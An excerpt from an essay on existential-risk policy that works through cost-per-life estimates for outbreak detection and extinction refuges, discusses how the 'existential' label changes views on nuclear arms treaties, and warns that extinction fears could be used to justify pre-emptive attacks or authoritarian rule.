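Most of the obvious precautions make sense whether or not the risk is existential. Suppose a system for detecting outbreaks cost $10 billion a year and made risk B a tenth less likely. Counting only outcomes short of extinction, it would save an expected 300,000 lives a year, at about $33,000 each. Governments in rich countries often spend far more than that to prevent one death. The same reasoning supports protecting nuclear warning systems, stockpiling vaccines and respirators, and testing AI models for dangerous biological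 help. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that the likelihood and scale of nuclear war and pandemics strongly justify prevention, even though it is unclear whether either could plausibly cause extinction.

The case for other policies depends heavily on counting future lives. Some participants in the Oxford survey recommended building refuges. Suppose that a refuge for 5,000 people cost $10 billion and lasted a century. Risks A and B together would have about a 0.6% chance of causing extinction in that time. If the refuge had an even chance of working, it would have a 0.3% chance of saving 5,000 people. That is 15 expected lives, at a cost of nearly $700 million each. Nobody counting only present lives would pay for it. But if the survivors' descendants would eventually number 10^16, the refuge would cost far less than a cent per expected life.

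The label can also affect arms control. Several participants in the same survey wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone concerned only with the number of deaths would value a treaty that reduced arsenals to just below that threshold only if it also lowered expected deaths. Someone who gives great weight to humanity's future could see going below the threshold as the most important thing a treaty did, and could even support a treaty like the invented one that raised expected deaths from 10 million to 15 million a year.

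Calling a risk existential can also make harmful policies look reasonable. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the argument that fear of extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive military attacks or authoritarian rule. In Bostrom's calculation, even a tiny cut in the risk outweighs millions of lives. A government that accepted this could defend almost any sacrifice with an estimate that nobody can check. For instance, it could defend bombing a foreign laboratory to prevent an engineered pandemic, even though the attack could start a nuclear war.
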